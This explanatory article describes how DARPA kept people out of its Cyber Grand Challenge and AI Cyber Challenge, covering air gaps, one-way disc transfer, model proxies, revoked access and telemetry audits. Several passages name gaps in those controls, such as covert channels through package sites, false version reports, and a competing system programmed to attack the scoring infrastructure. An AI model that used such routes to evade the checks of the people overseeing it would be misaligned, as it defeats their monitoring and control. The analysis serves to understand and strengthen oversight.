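# Zero-human-intervention rules in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge

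## What were the two competitions, and what did they ask of machines?

The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) were prize competitions in which teams built computer systems to find and repair flaws in software. Teams could not intervene while their systems competed. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, ran both. CGC began in October 2013 and ended with a final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. AIxCC ran from August 2023 to August 2025, and its entrants could use large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text and code.

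DARPA calls an entry a cyber reasoning system (CRS). A CRS is a program, usually spread over many computers, that finds software flaws, proves they are real and patches them without a person directing it.

### The task, by example

Suppose a clinic's booking program, written in the language C, sets aside 16 characters of memory for a patient's name and copies in whatever the patient types without checking the length. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets some input make the program crash or misbehave in a way an attacker could use. A name of 200 letters runs past the end of its space and overwrites whatever is next in memory, which may include the address of the instruction the program will carry out next. If the letters are random, the address becomes nonsense and the program crashes. An attacker who chooses the letters carefully can replace it with an address that lets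 them take control of the program.

The 200-letter name is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that demonstrates the flaw. Anyone can run the program on it and watch the crash, so it is much harder to dispute than a warning that some line of code looks dangerous. The CGC final required more of a PoV than AIxCC did. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) gave two ways to prove a flaw in that final. A system could force a rival's program to jump to an address agreed with the referee's software, with a second agreed value in one of the processor's registers (its small working stores), or it could read a secret value from the program's memory. AIxCC required only a crash that the organisers could reproduce, much as CGC's qualifying event had required only a crash typical of corrupted memory. A PoV from the 2016 final is therefore stronger evidence of danger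 than one from 2025, and the counts from the two finals are not directly comparable.

A patch is a change to the program meant to remove the flaw while keeping the program working. Here, one extra line that shortens any name too long for its space would be enough. A line that rejected every name would also stop the crash, but the clinic could no longer take bookings, so the organisers of both competitions tested whether patched software still worked as intended.

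Fuzzing is a standard way to find such flaws. It runs the program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. Going through the clinic's login page and booking form each time would be slow, so programmers write a harness, a small program that feeds input directly to one part of the software, here the code that copies the name. In AIxCC, the organisers supplied at least one harness with each scored task, and a flaw counted only if an input fed through a harness could trigger the crash. CGC's programs were small enough to attack as a whole, over a network.

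A cyber reasoning system has to join these jobs into one chain. It fuzzes the software it receives and analyses the code for weak places that random inputs are unlikely to reach. When an input crashes the program, the system reruns it to confirm the crash, drafts a patch, rebuilds the program, checks that the crash is gone and the program still works, and submits the results. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of AIxCC by finalists and organisers, describes two routes to a PoV that five of the seven finalists ran side by side. One was fuzzing, often with starting inputs from a language model. In the other, a language model picked out suspicious code and tried to write an input that would break it. The routes helped each other, because even the model's failed attempts were good starting inputs for the fuzzer.

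### The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2013 to 2016

DARPA (2013) announced CGC on 22 October 2013 as a tournament for fully automatic network defence. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event* reports that 104 teams registered and 28 got through two practice events to the qualifier. At the qualifier on 3 June 2015, the systems had 24 hours to work through 131 programs written for the event, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive. The top seven teams went on to the final. Under DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014), some teams worked on DARPA contracts and the rest funded themselves, with a prize of about $750,000 for each self-funded team that reached the final. The finalists ranged from a group of Raytheon engineers to a two-person team from Moscow, Idaho.

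The software was deliberately artificial. DARPA (2014) released a platform for it called DECREE, an extension of Linux whose programs run nowhere else, so an attack devised for the contest could not hurt anybody outside it. DECREE also kept the problem small. DARPA's plans gave programs seven functions for using the operating system, where ordinary Linux offers hundreds. But the task was made harder by giving the systems only compiled programs, the machine code that a processor runs, without the source code that programmers write.

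In the final, the systems attacked each other while each defended a server running the same set of programs as its rivals' servers. DARPA's *World’s First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, the programme for the evening, lists three jobs: patch the flaws, keep the programs running properly, and prove flaws in opponents' copies. The referee mixed the attacks in with ordinary requests, and DARPA hid the origin of each connection, so a defending system had to judge traffic by its content. Up to 30 programs could be in play at once, and each round lasted at least four minutes. A system that replaced a program scored nothing for that program for one round while the change went in, and its opponents could examine the replacement before it went live. Each system therefore had to work out which repairs were worth the downtime. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, records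 96 rounds in a little over nine hours.

### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

AIxCC replaced made-up programs with software that people depend on. DARPA ran it with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied technology and credits. Zhang and colleagues count 42 teams at the start, while DARPA (2024) reports nearly 40 systems in the semifinal of August 2024. Those systems worked on modified versions of five open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, the automation server Jenkins and the document reader Apache Tika. Seven teams advanced, and each received $2 million and had a year to improve its system.

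For the final stage, DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) scheduled three exhibition rounds as unscored rehearsals, starting in April 2025, and then one scored round, due to open on 24 June. DARPA announced the winners on 8 August. According to Zhang and colleagues, the scored round lasted about 143 hours and had 53 challenges in C and Java, but five didn't count because they came without harnesses. Each team had a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language-model use. The 48 scored challenges drew on 24 projects, ranging in size from libexif, a photo-metadata library with about 16,000 lines of code, to Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million.

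The organisers wrote most of the planted vulnerabilities by hand, using old bugs as inspiration, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. Systems could also score points for zero-days, which are real flaws that nobody had publicly reported or fixed. In some challenges, the systems had to search a whole project. In others, about two thirds of the scored ones, they received a recent code change and had to find what it had broken or exposed, which is closer to a maintainer's daily work. They also had to judge whether incoming bug reports were true and state which patch belonged to which flaw.

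Systems in AIxCC did not attack each other, but they affected each other's scores because DARPA tested every patch against the proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) from all the teams and the organisers. A patch that stopped only one known input could fail against a rival's input.

| | Cyber Grand Challenge | AI Cyber Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2013 to August 2016 | August 2023 to August 2025 |
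| Field | 104 teams registered, 28 in the qualifier, 7 in the final | About 40 in the semifinal, 7 in the final |
| Software | Small compiled programs, written for the contest | Source code of real C and Java projects, mostly with planted flaws |
| Scored final | 96 rounds in about 9 hours | About 143 hours |
| Systems attack each other | Yes | No |
| Top three prizes | $2 million, $1 million, $750,000 | $4 million, $3 million, $1.5 million |
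| Winner | Mayhem, by ForAllSecure | Atlantis, by Team Atlanta |

The AIxCC prizes in the table are the smaller part of the money. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) budgeted a total of $29.5 million, including up to $21 million for small businesses at the start and for the seven semifinal winners. In return, the finalists had to publish their systems as open-source software.

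### Why DARPA wanted no people in play

The stated reason for excluding people from CGC was speed. When DARPA launched the contest, programme manager Mike Walker explained that experts normally identify an attack, write a patch and distribute it to users, which can take months from the first attack. He wanted to take the response "from zero-day to zero-second", and a defence that has to act within seconds leaves no time for a person to read the code.

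Experts already had tools to help them, such as fuzzing, and the 2014 rules list half a dozen. But no system combined these tools and decided what to do between one and the next, which had been the analyst's job. Barring the analyst forced teams to automate that work too. DARPA had in mind the precedent of its earlier Grand Challenges for driverless vehicles, which Walker credited with starting the self-driving car industry.

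CGC took its format from capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, in which hackers attack, and often also defend, prepared software for points. Experts had competed against each other in this way for more than 20 years. The best-known CTF takes place at DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference in Las Vegas, and DARPA held the CGC final alongside it. Legitimate Business Syndicate, which organised the DEF CON contest at the time, described CGC as "Capture The Flag for autonomous computers". The format gave DARPA a test that experts already respected. It also made the ban on human intervention necessary for a second reason, because if a strong hacker could step in at a difficult moment, nobody could tell whether the hacker or the machine had earned the score.

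Speed is a weaker reason for the ban on human intervention in AIxCC. Faster submissions earned more points, but in a 143-hour round a person could have briefly checked each patch without losing much. DARPA's case rested more on labour. In DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), its director, Stephen Winchell, called current methods slow, expensive and dependent on a limited workforce. Volunteers also maintain much of the open-source code in question. If experts are scarce, it is useful to learn what a system can do without them.

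### Help before, during and after play

People can help a machine before, during or after play, and DARPA banned only help during play. Before play, a team designs its system, writes the code and tunes it on practice problems, while the organisers choose the software and plant the flaws. During play, help would mean steering the system towards a promising piece of code, restarting a part that has crashed, or repairing a bug in the system itself. After play, people check the submissions, select which findings to pass on and report the results. A system is autonomous during play if no team member can act on it between the start and end of a scored event, however much help it had earlier.

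The CGC rules state that "no human assistance is permitted during either event", meaning the qualifier and the final. The same rules let finalists bring handmade patches and attacks to the Trials, readiness tests that they had to pass before the final. DARPA also had no objection when one team asked whether its system could text members' phones during practice matches and play semi-autonomously. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Event Information for Finalists* (2016) scheduled remote access to end on the afternoon of 3 August, the day before the final, and to resume once DARPA had verified the scores. After a catastrophic hardware failure, referees could try to revive a system using discs the team had handed in beforehand, but without the team's help.

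AIxCC repeated this pattern in every round. DARPA withdrew the teams' access when each round opened, including the exhibition rounds, and gave them their data afterwards so that they could improve their systems for the next one. A bug fix that an engineer made in May 2025 therefore counted as preparation for the scored round, while the same fix during that round would have broken the rules. DARPA set some limits on preparation, such as a rule against models that worked as a lookup table from known projects to their vulnerabilities, but it left the ordinary work of building and tuning to the teams.

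Work done after play ended could change the results. A DARPA verification team worked until 7 August 2016, three days after the final, to settle third place (DARPA, 2016). In 2025 DARPA first reported that the AIxCC final had contained 70 planted vulnerabilities, then corrected the figure to 63. The systems had found 54 of them, so the correction raised their success rate from 77% to 86%.

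## How did the Cyber Grand Challenge keep people out of its 2016 final?

The CGC rules banned human help, but DARPA relied mainly on physical barriers to enforce the ban in the final. It ran the systems on its own hardware, planned to cut the teams' connection 18 hours before play, and let only the referees and the programme manager near the machines. The qualifier a year earlier had no such barriers, and DARPA largely took the teams' word that their systems had run without human help.

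### The written ban

DARPA's rules of November 2014 prohibited human assistance only "in any cyber reasoning processes, including reverse engineering and patch formulation". Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. People could not analyse the programs that the systems had to attack and defend, but the wording left open whether somebody could restart a crashed server. DARPA had used the same words in the May 2014 version, and the only changes it listed for November were to application deadlines.

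A team that broke the ban faced disqualification and possible action under federal law. DARPA also promised safeguards, but it refused to describe them or say when it would inspect, because a safeguard might stop working once teams knew about it. It provided an email address for reporting human interference. The secrecy may have deterred cheating, but it also means outsiders cannot judge how good the safeguards were.

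For a while DARPA had not decided how strictly to apply the ban in the final. In September 2015, three months after the qualifier, DARPA asked for public comments on how much debugging to allow, meaning work by team members to find and fix faults in their own systems. It put forward four possibilities:

- A team could debug whenever it liked, but its system would go offline meanwhile, and it could score nothing more on any challenge already released to it.
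- Scheduled debugging breaks would divide the final into stages, each with fresh challenges.
- Teams could work on their systems for an opening period and then had to leave them alone.
- Nobody could debug anything, and even catastrophic errors would stand.

DARPA chose the last option on 27 May 2016, ten weeks before the final, after reading the comments and watching the Trials and practice matches. It wrote, "All rounds of CFE [the final event] will be computed autonomously." A total ban on debugging is also the easiest option to enforce, because referees only have to keep everyone out. Under the first option, they would have had to track which challenges each team could have seen.

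### Cutting the connection

Each team's system ran on a supercomputer supplied by DARPA, according to Communications of the ACM. DARPA's information for finalists offered teams only remote access to these machines, over an encrypted internet connection. Teams therefore could not hide a radio transmitter or a spare network card in their racks. Such hardware would have made the machines' later isolation much less convincing.

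The first deadline was 28 July, a week before play, when DARPA planned to start moving the machines onto the stage in the Paris hotel's ballroom. DARPA warned that it might not be able to reconnect the teams afterwards, so before the move each system had to be able to start up "ready to compete" with nobody logged in to help. One team asked to set the order in which its computers would power up, but DARPA refused. DARPA hoped to restore access at 15:00 on 1 August, which would give the teams two more days for adjustments.

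That access was due to end permanently at 15:00 on 3 August. DARPA planned to remove the cables that had carried it and then certify the air gap, the physical separation of the competition network from every other network. After that, the systems might face several competitions, and DARPA would not announce which one was the final. It gave no reason for this, but one effect was that a system had to treat every match as the final, and its team could not set it up to do something special at nine the next morning. The referees could also test the sealed machines without revealing when the final began. It is unclear how many extra matches they ran, if any.

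Cutting the connection didn't stop people from putting knowledge into a system beforehand. A team that got the final's programs in July, for example, could have analysed them by hand and loaded the answers. To prevent this, DARPA scored the final only on new programs written for its DECREE platform. It claimed in its 2014 FAQ that these constraints would ensure that the systems used only knowledge from automatic processes.

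Teams could build a lot of human knowledge about the kinds of program to expect into their systems. They had more than two years to study the platform, and DARPA published sample programs and its guidelines for challenge authors. Teams could not include knowledge of a particular program unless somebody leaked it, and DARPA kept teams and challenge authors apart. It barred people it paid to support the challenge from competing, and it told teams that challenge authors would not see their technical papers.

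### Inside the air gap

According to Lunge Technology's archive, play ran from just after 9:00 to 18:13 local time on 4 August. If DARPA disconnected the teams on schedule, they had been cut off from their systems for about 27 hours when play ended.

DARPA's plan, written ten days before the final, allowed only the referees and the programme manager, Mike Walker, to cross the air gap, and nobody could take a wireless device across. According to *DARPA*, a Department of Defense article from the week of the final, the stage held 15 air-gapped supercomputers and eight referees oversaw the play. *Communications of the ACM* also describes the air gap, as well as a lounge next to the stage where the teams could follow the results but not intervene.

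DARPA still had to get the results from the isolated machines to the audience. It had promised a "data diode", a link that carries data in one direction only, and it used a robot that handled discs. Communications of the ACM reports that this Blu-ray robot was the only data link between the machines and the outside world. The hardware supplier Advanced HPC describes the robot carrying discs to a reader beyond the air gap, although it calls them CDs. An ordinary network cable would have been simpler, but it can carry data both ways, and spectators cannot see which way the data is going, whereas anyone in the room could watch the robot move a disc.

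DARPA wanted the whole setup to be visible. The event crew left the power and data cables, which a hotel would normally hide, in plain sight so that people could look for hidden connections. Teams could watch the entire computation, but the public saw less because the evening show, which began at 17:00, replayed the day's rounds on a compressed timescale. The rival teams were therefore the most useful witnesses, since they had the expertise to notice something odd and a financial reason to complain about it.

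DARPA also planned a certificate stating that the final had run autonomously. Everyone involved in building, hosting, refereeing and managing the challenge was to sign it during the event, and teams could sign if they wished. It is unclear whether anyone did, because the certificate isn't mentioned in the announcement of the audited results (DARPA, 2016) or in the accounts by the Department of Defense and Communications of the ACM. Signatures from losing teams would have been better evidence than those from staff, which would have added little to DARPA's public statements.

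### What happened if a machine broke down

A system that nobody can touch may fail because of an ordinary fault, such as a dead power supply. DARPA told teams that it would not replace failed computers within a system during the final and that they should design for such failures. One team prepared by running a program that corrupted its system's memory and shut down its computers at random.

DARPA set strict conditions for using the discs described earlier to recover from a catastrophic hardware failure. The discs had to be sealed and contain everything needed for the recovery, along with instructions a stranger could follow. DARPA warned that unclear instructions would make the recovery more likely to fail. Walker alone would decide whether a hardware failure counted as catastrophic and whether to stop play for it. DARPA would destroy the discs after the final.

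This procedure had two small gaps. Teams could mail their discs by 25 July or hand them in at a captains' meeting that began at 16:00 on 3 August, an hour after the scheduled disconnection. A disc could therefore hold a slightly newer version of a system than the one on stage, although that version would enter play only if the hardware broke down badly enough. A team could also encrypt its discs and reveal the passphrase only after such a breakdown. The team would then have sent the referees a message during play, but a passphrase fixed in advance could hardly have contained advice about a challenge.

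None of the three accounts of the final mentions a recovery, so there probably wasn't one, though the accounts may have left it out. The rule covered only hardware, so a system with faulty software had to recover on its own. Mayhem, which won, had what Communications of the ACM calls an availability crisis in mid-game, and its team could only watch.

### The 2015 qualifier relied on the teams' word

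DARPA ran the qualifier over the internet on 3 June 2015, and each team used computers under its own control. A few days beforehand, teams could download the challenges as an encrypted file. According to DARPA's *Event FAQ*, DARPA then published the key, and teams had until noon on 4 June to upload their patches and proofs of vulnerability. They could submit as often as they liked, but only the latest valid submission for each program counted.

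The encryption kept anyone from reading the programs before the key was released. After that, no physical barrier prevented a team member from opening a program, finding its flaw by hand and submitting the answer as the machine's.

A month before the qualifier, one team asked DARPA what counted as human assistance. It listed nine situations, from rebooting a server to finding a crash by hand, and said it was very unsure about four of them. DARPA answered with a test based on "fruit of the poisonous tree", a term in American criminal law for evidence that the police obtained through an illegal search. DARPA applied the term to anything a person learned by analysing the challenges. Anyone who had such knowledge, from whatever source, could no longer modify the system.

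During play, this test allowed team members to restart servers after a power cut, launch the system's programs by hand, split an oversized file into pieces for it and package its results for upload. They could also find and fix bugs in the system's own code, such as a misspelt variable name that made it crash, and start it again.

The same engineer would break the rules by running a challenge in a debugger, noticing a crash that the system had missed, and fixing the bug that made the system miss it. The rules also prohibited writing a proof of vulnerability by hand or working out how to make an unreliable one more reliable.

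DARPA called the distinction clear-cut, and in principle it is. But two engineers could make the same correction to the same code, one legally and the other not, depending on what each had looked at beforehand. Nobody outside the team could tell the difference, so the test helped honest teams follow the rule but did little to deter dishonest ones.

DARPA checked the successful teams afterwards. To reach the final, a team had to demonstrate its system during a site visit by analysing software that DARPA officials brought, though not all of the hardware had to be there. The visit would expose a team with no working system, but it could not show that the system had done all the work on 3 June. A team with a decent system and a few crashes that people had produced by hand might have passed. Self-funded teams also had a financial incentive to cheat, since they won a prize just for reaching the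 final.

The qualifier was not strictly autonomous during play, because team members could act on their systems throughout the 24 hours. DARPA let people keep the systems running but left the reasoning to the machines. There is no sign that any team cheated, but even if every team was honest, the qualifier's results are weaker evidence than the final's of what a machine can do alone.

### What depended on the referees

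By 2016 DARPA relied mostly on its own staff, and much less on the teams' word, to ensure that people stayed out of the competition, as the table shows.

| Measure in the final | What it ruled out | What still depended on DARPA's people |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's own hardware, with remote access only | A team hiding a transmitter or second connection in its rack | Care in setting up and moving the machines |
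| Disconnection the day before | Team members steering or repairing a system in play | A proper check that no connection remained |
| Unannounced competitions | Preparing a system for a known start | Keeping the start secret |
| Air gap | Outsiders reaching the machines by cable or on foot | The conduct of the few people who could cross |
| Disc robot | Commands coming back along the results link | Discs travelling outwards only |
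| New programs | Human analysis of the final's challenges before play | No leaks from authors or staff |
| Sealed recovery discs | A team repairing its own broken system | The decision to use them, and the reinstallation |

The referees also had considerable power over the contest itself. DARPA's event plan for the final let them modify the competition's own software at any time, on their expert judgement, and if possible during the unscored breaks between rounds. They could bring in spare equipment from inside the air gap, withdraw a challenge that put the event at risk, or discard a round, for instance if the server that a system was defending had failed. The competitors were autonomous, but people ran the contest. A biased referee could have changed the ranking by discarding the right round, without touching anyone's system.

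DARPA limited this power by fixing its plans in advance. It promised to publish a cryptographic commitment to the event plan before play began. This was a string of characters computed from the document, which would no longer match if anyone changed the text. After the final, DARPA would release the plan so anyone could check that the two matched. It therefore could not secretly reorder the challenges to help a favourite. It could still drop a challenge as too risky, and nobody could tell from the commitment whether the risk was real.

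It took similar care over chance. The competition software needed random numbers, among other things for the secret values that attackers tried to read from a rival's memory. It generated them all from a single starting number, the seed. Whoever chose the seed could predict everything that followed, so DARPA asked each of the seven teams for a phrase, added one of its own, and combined them:

seed = H(team 1, phrase 1) XOR … XOR H(team 7, phrase 7) XOR H(DARPA, DARPA's phrase)

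H is the hash function SHA-384, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. XOR combines these strings bit by bit, giving a 1 wherever an odd number of them have a 1. Changing any one phrase therefore changes the whole seed unpredictably. DARPA committed to its own phrase on 10 June 2016, a week before the teams' deadline, so it could not choose one after seeing theirs to get a seed it wanted. The teams did not know DARPA's phrase. Shellphish, which finished third, submitted "Shell we play a game?"

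This protected the teams against a rigged seed, but the seed could still have leaked. DARPA had all eight phrases by mid-June and could calculate the seed well before the final. If an employee had given it to a team before the disconnection, that team might have been able to predict the secret values.

Captains and organisers could also still talk during the final. DARPA scheduled a second captains' meeting for 16:00 on 4 August, when the systems had about two more hours to play. The captains could not reach the machines, but the organisers they were due to meet worked with people who could. The separation between teams and machines at that point therefore depended on the organisers' discretion as well as on the air gap. Nothing in the accounts of the final suggests that anyone abused this contact.

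A team could also have programmed its system in advance to attack the scoring software instead of its opponents. The air gap would not have stopped this, because the system was already inside it. DARPA set aside time in each round to inspect the patches and network filters the systems submitted. Thompson and Vidas (2018) built an analysis system to check submitted software for attempts to subvert the competition's infrastructure, partly to give competitors evidence that everyone had kept to the rules. They had worked on CGC for about three years, according to Forensic Focus' *CGC Monitor*, a transcript of their talk on the subject.

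## How did the AI Cyber Challenge keep people out in 2024 and 2025?

In AIxCC, DARPA kept people out by controlling accounts and network connections. For the semifinal in August 2024, teams handed in their code more than three weeks early and the organisers ran it. For the scored round in 2025, each team installed its own system on rented cloud computers, and DARPA revoked the team's access when the round opened. Neither event had an air gap like the one in 2016, because the systems needed language models that ran on outside companies' servers.

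### The 2024 semifinal

DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) gave teams until 15 July to finish. Each team had a private repository on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the organisers collected the version that the team had tagged as its entry. Teams could not correct mistakes they found between the deadline and the semifinal, which took place at DEF CON between 8 and 11 August.

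The organisers then installed the systems themselves. A program converted each team's setup files into instructions for a cluster of three computers, each with 64 virtual processor cores and 256 gigabytes of memory. The computers were the same for every team, and no team could add a machine or start its system by hand. DARPA scheduled a practice window from 30 May to 8 July, in which teams could submit a system and see whether it solved sample challenges automatically.

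The computers had no access to the internet, which DARPA said would make the event more reliable and fairer, and leave less to attack. Their only outside connections were one for receiving challenges and sending submissions, and another for reaching language models through a proxy (a server that forwards requests for other computers). The proxy passed requests only to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's AzureML service, and only for models on a list that DARPA was due to publish by 1 May. Teams could not use models they had trained or tuned themselves.

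The proxy blocked an obvious way to cheat. If teams had been free to run a "model" on their own servers, a team member could have typed hints, and the replies would have been hard to tell from a model's. The proxy sent every question to a company on DARPA's list and let the organisers keep their own record of the traffic. DARPA gave transparency as one reason for the proxy but didn't mention hidden human help.

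*Two-year Recap* (lkmidas, 2025) is a blogger's account of the semifinal from inside the team 42-b3yond-6ug. The team's system ran once, on the three fixed computers, and made no progress on one or two of the five projects. The logs later showed a kind of build error the team had not seen in testing. Someone might have fixed the build and restarted the system, but no team member had access, so the team scored nothing on those projects.

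### The 2025 scored round

Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers could relax the restrictions for the final because only seven teams reached it. Each finalist installed its own system on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in an account that DARPA paid for. In version 2 of its guide to the final, dated 6 June 2025, DARPA set the opening for 15:00 UTC on 26 June, two days later than first planned. By then each system had to be running and have passed an automatic health check. After a single setup command, it had to be able to receive tasks without further help.

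DARPA then revoked the teams' access to the accounts that held their machines. After that, according to lkmidas, the only communication was between the competition's interface, which sent out tasks, and the team's system, which worked on them.

The final demanded more autonomy than the semifinal in one respect. A system could now rent more computers when busy and drop them when idle, but it had to stay within its budgets for cloud computing and language models. Anything it submitted after using up either budget would not count towards its score, and its team could not step in to slow its spending.

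DARPA promised to restore teams' access within seven days of the end of each round. Before then, it gave each team the telemetry from its system, which is the record of activity that the system sends to the organisers while it runs. DARPA said it delayed access to encourage teams to rely on this telemetry for feedback. Whether or not DARPA intended this, the delay also helps an audit, because the organisers had their copy of the records before a team could change anything on its machines.

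Team Atlanta, which won the competition, caught a serious bug a few hours after submitting its final version and a few hours before the deadline. The bug was in a line of code meant to stop the system from writing patches for harnesses, and the team says that line nearly destroyed its chances. If the team had caught the bug after the deadline, its system would have run with it for the whole round.

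During the round, DARPA allowed a system to connect only to:

- the competition's interface, over an encrypted link
- commercial language models that the organisers had approved
- the resources it needed to build and run the harnesses.

Teams could not use other companies' computers or any private online service unless the organisers had put it on an approved list. Like the proxy in 2024, this rule prevented a team member from posing as a model on a server outside Azure.

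### Checks on the teams' software

DARPA also made rules about what the teams installed, because cutting off a team achieves little if its system contains a hidden way back in or differs from the one the team declared.

Each system had to report its status when the round opened, and the report had to match the tagged release in the team's repository. This was presumably meant to stop a team from declaring one program and running another. The check is weak on its own, because a system could be programmed to report a false version. But teams also had to supply instructions for reproducing the system, so the organisers could rebuild it from the declared code. They could not expect identical results from the copy, since language models often produce different outputs from the same input.

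DARPA dropped its ban on custom models for the final. A team that wanted to use one needed approval at least seven days before the round opened and had to run the model inside Azure. It also had to give the organisers everything needed to retrain the model, including the scripts and either the training data or a way to get it. The model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, had to be public. These conditions let the organisers check what had gone into the model, since nobody can tell by reading the weights whether a team has hidden answers in them. Teams that disguised a model's contents risked disqualification.

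There was only one such model to check. Zhang and colleagues report that two teams tuned open models, but only one used its tuned model in the final. lkmidas identifies that team as Team Atlanta, which had tuned a Llama model to choose which code to give its patch-writing component.

DARPA called any attempt to get around the network limits "phoning home", and the penalty was disqualification. A team with a secret connection would have risked its chance at the $4 million first prize. To catch violations, DARPA said it would place "various sensors" in the infrastructure and keep records for audits. It did not say what the sensors would detect, so outsiders know little about them, as with CGC's undisclosed safeguards.

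The best check open to outsiders was to read the finalists' code, which DARPA gave them two weeks after the final to publish. Anyone could then search the winner's code for a hidden channel for human input, including the six losing finalists, who had the expertise to recognise one. The search would miss a channel that a team had left out of its published code, so it is reliable only if the organisers checked that the published code matched the code that ran in the final.

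### No plain ban in writing

The CGC rules explicitly prohibited human assistance, but Version 5 of the AIxCC Rules, from March 2024, does not. It lists conduct that could lead to disqualification, such as flooding a rival's network, tampering with the scoring or intimidating people. Version 2 of the final's guide adds nine more specific headings, but none of them prohibits a person from helping a system during a round.

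The closest wording to a rule against human intervention describes the systems or the event. In the guide to the final, DARPA defined an entry as a system "capable of automatically processing" the challenges. In the semifinal guide, DARPA wrote that "AIxCC is an automated competition", but it was explaining why the scoring should be mostly automatic.

DARPA could disqualify anyone for violating "the spirit of the competition", and the people involved seem to have had no doubt that this ruled out human help. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, wrote that "human interaction was strictly prohibited". Zhang and colleagues, who include organisers, say that every round of the final required fully autonomous operation. When DARPA announced the results, it called the entries "novel autonomous systems".

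Version 5 of the Rules and the guide to the final show that DARPA relied on cutting access, but DARPA may also have put an explicit ban in another document. The guide referred teams to the Rules for the official opening times of the rounds, which Version 5 doesn't contain, so there may have been a later version. Any additional document that DARPA issued would have had the same authority as the Rules.

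Restricting access to the systems left DARPA with little need to explain which repairs counted as human assistance. It had to explain this for the 2015 qualifier, because team members could touch their systems throughout.

In principle, a team member could still have helped a system through the connections that DARPA left open. To build the harnesses, a system might need outside software packages. If it got them from a public site where anyone can upload files, a team member could have left a message there for it to collect. The system would have used a permitted connection, so DARPA might have had trouble calling this phoning home. A plain ban on human help would have covered this, but without one, DARPA would have had to appeal to the spirit of the competition. There is no sign that any team tried this.

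### What ran on other companies' servers

The seven systems in the final round worked without their own teams, but they relied throughout on services that other people maintained. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems sent 1.9 million queries to language models at a cost of $82,000, an average of nearly four queries a second over the round's 143 hours. Most went to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Staff at these companies keep the servers running and can change a model or limit its use, and Microsoft's staff do the same for Azure.

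It is hard to see how a team could have used these services to get help. The organisers supplied the access keys for the commercial models, so the systems did not depend on the teams' own accounts. DARPA also barred companies that collaborated on the competition from entering, and barred their employees from entering as part of their jobs. A dishonest employee could still have slipped a hint into a reply, and one hint among 1.9 million replies would be very hard to find. But the employee would have needed to pick out a particular team's queries and would have needed a reason to help that team.

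The 2025 records of this traffic were weaker than those the organisers could collect in 2024, when the proxy let them record every request in one place. For the 2025 final, DARPA relied on telemetry sent by the systems themselves. Zhang and colleagues found these records incomplete and out of order. Teams had uploaded only some of their logs, to avoid slowing their systems down, and did not have to guarantee the order of events across their many machines. The organisers had designed the telemetry mainly for scoring and live monitoring, and nobody can use it to confirm that no outside message reached a system.

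DARPA also planned to use this telemetry to calculate each team's spending on models. A system that left out some of its queries would have appeared to spend less than it did. The organisers had issued the keys, so they could presumably have compared the totals with the companies' bills.

The failures that nobody repaired are better evidence that the teams were locked out. Zhang and colleagues report that Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third of the round's seven phases, and Theori's after the fourth. The two teams finished second and third, separated by 8.7 points and $1.5 million in prize money, so either would have had a strong reason to restart its system if it could. Lacrosse's system also failed, crashing when it ran out of computing resources.

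The team 42-b3yond-6ug chose familiar techniques because it feared a breakdown that nobody could fix. Its system kept running, but the team lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its patch submitter. lkmidas says the team had added the submitter very close to the deadline.

At least four of the seven teams therefore had a serious problem during the round and did not step in to fix it. This is weaker evidence about the teams whose systems ran well, since they had no obvious fault to repair. But the same restrictions applied to every team, so they probably kept those teams from intervening too.

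### Votes during a round

DARPA set up an arbitration process for problems that came up during a round. If the organisers could not resolve an issue, they would take it to DARPA's leadership with a list of possible actions. The leadership could decide alone or let the teams vote. For a vote, the organisers would describe the issue and the options in a shared chat channel. Teams had 24 hours to consider them, and then each team leader would email a vote to DARPA. DARPA's programme manager would break a tie.

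DARPA wanted to avoid the appearance that the organisers were biased. In 2016 the referees could withdraw a challenge or discard a round without asking the competitors, so this process gave teams more say. It also meant that team leaders might make decisions about a round while their systems were competing in it.

A vote would not in itself have given anyone access to a system, but DARPA set no limits on the options, so the organisers could in theory have proposed letting teams repair their systems. It would probably have come too late for the challenges in progress. According to Zhang and colleagues, systems had 12 hours to search a whole project and six to examine a code change, so either kind of challenge would have ended before the 24 hours were up unless the organisers paused it.

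It is unclear whether DARPA ever used the process. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor lkmidas mentions a vote or a breach of the rules. The lack of any mention by Zhang and colleagues is stronger evidence, because they had the organisers' competition database and held discussions with all seven finalist teams. A losing team that suspected cheating could have told them. But they were mainly studying techniques and results, so they may have left out a minor dispute. The teams probably never voted to allow repairs, since the stopped systems stayed down.

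### Comparison with the air gap of 2016

| | 2016 final | 2024 semifinal | 2025 scored round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who installed the systems | Teams, remotely, on DARPA's computers | Organisers | Teams, on Azure |
| Planned end of team access | 18 hours before play | More than three weeks before play | When the round opened |
| Connections during play | None, apart from a robot carrying discs out | Competition interface and model proxy | Competition interface, approved models and build resources |
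| Outsiders the systems relied on during play | None | Model companies | Model and cloud companies |

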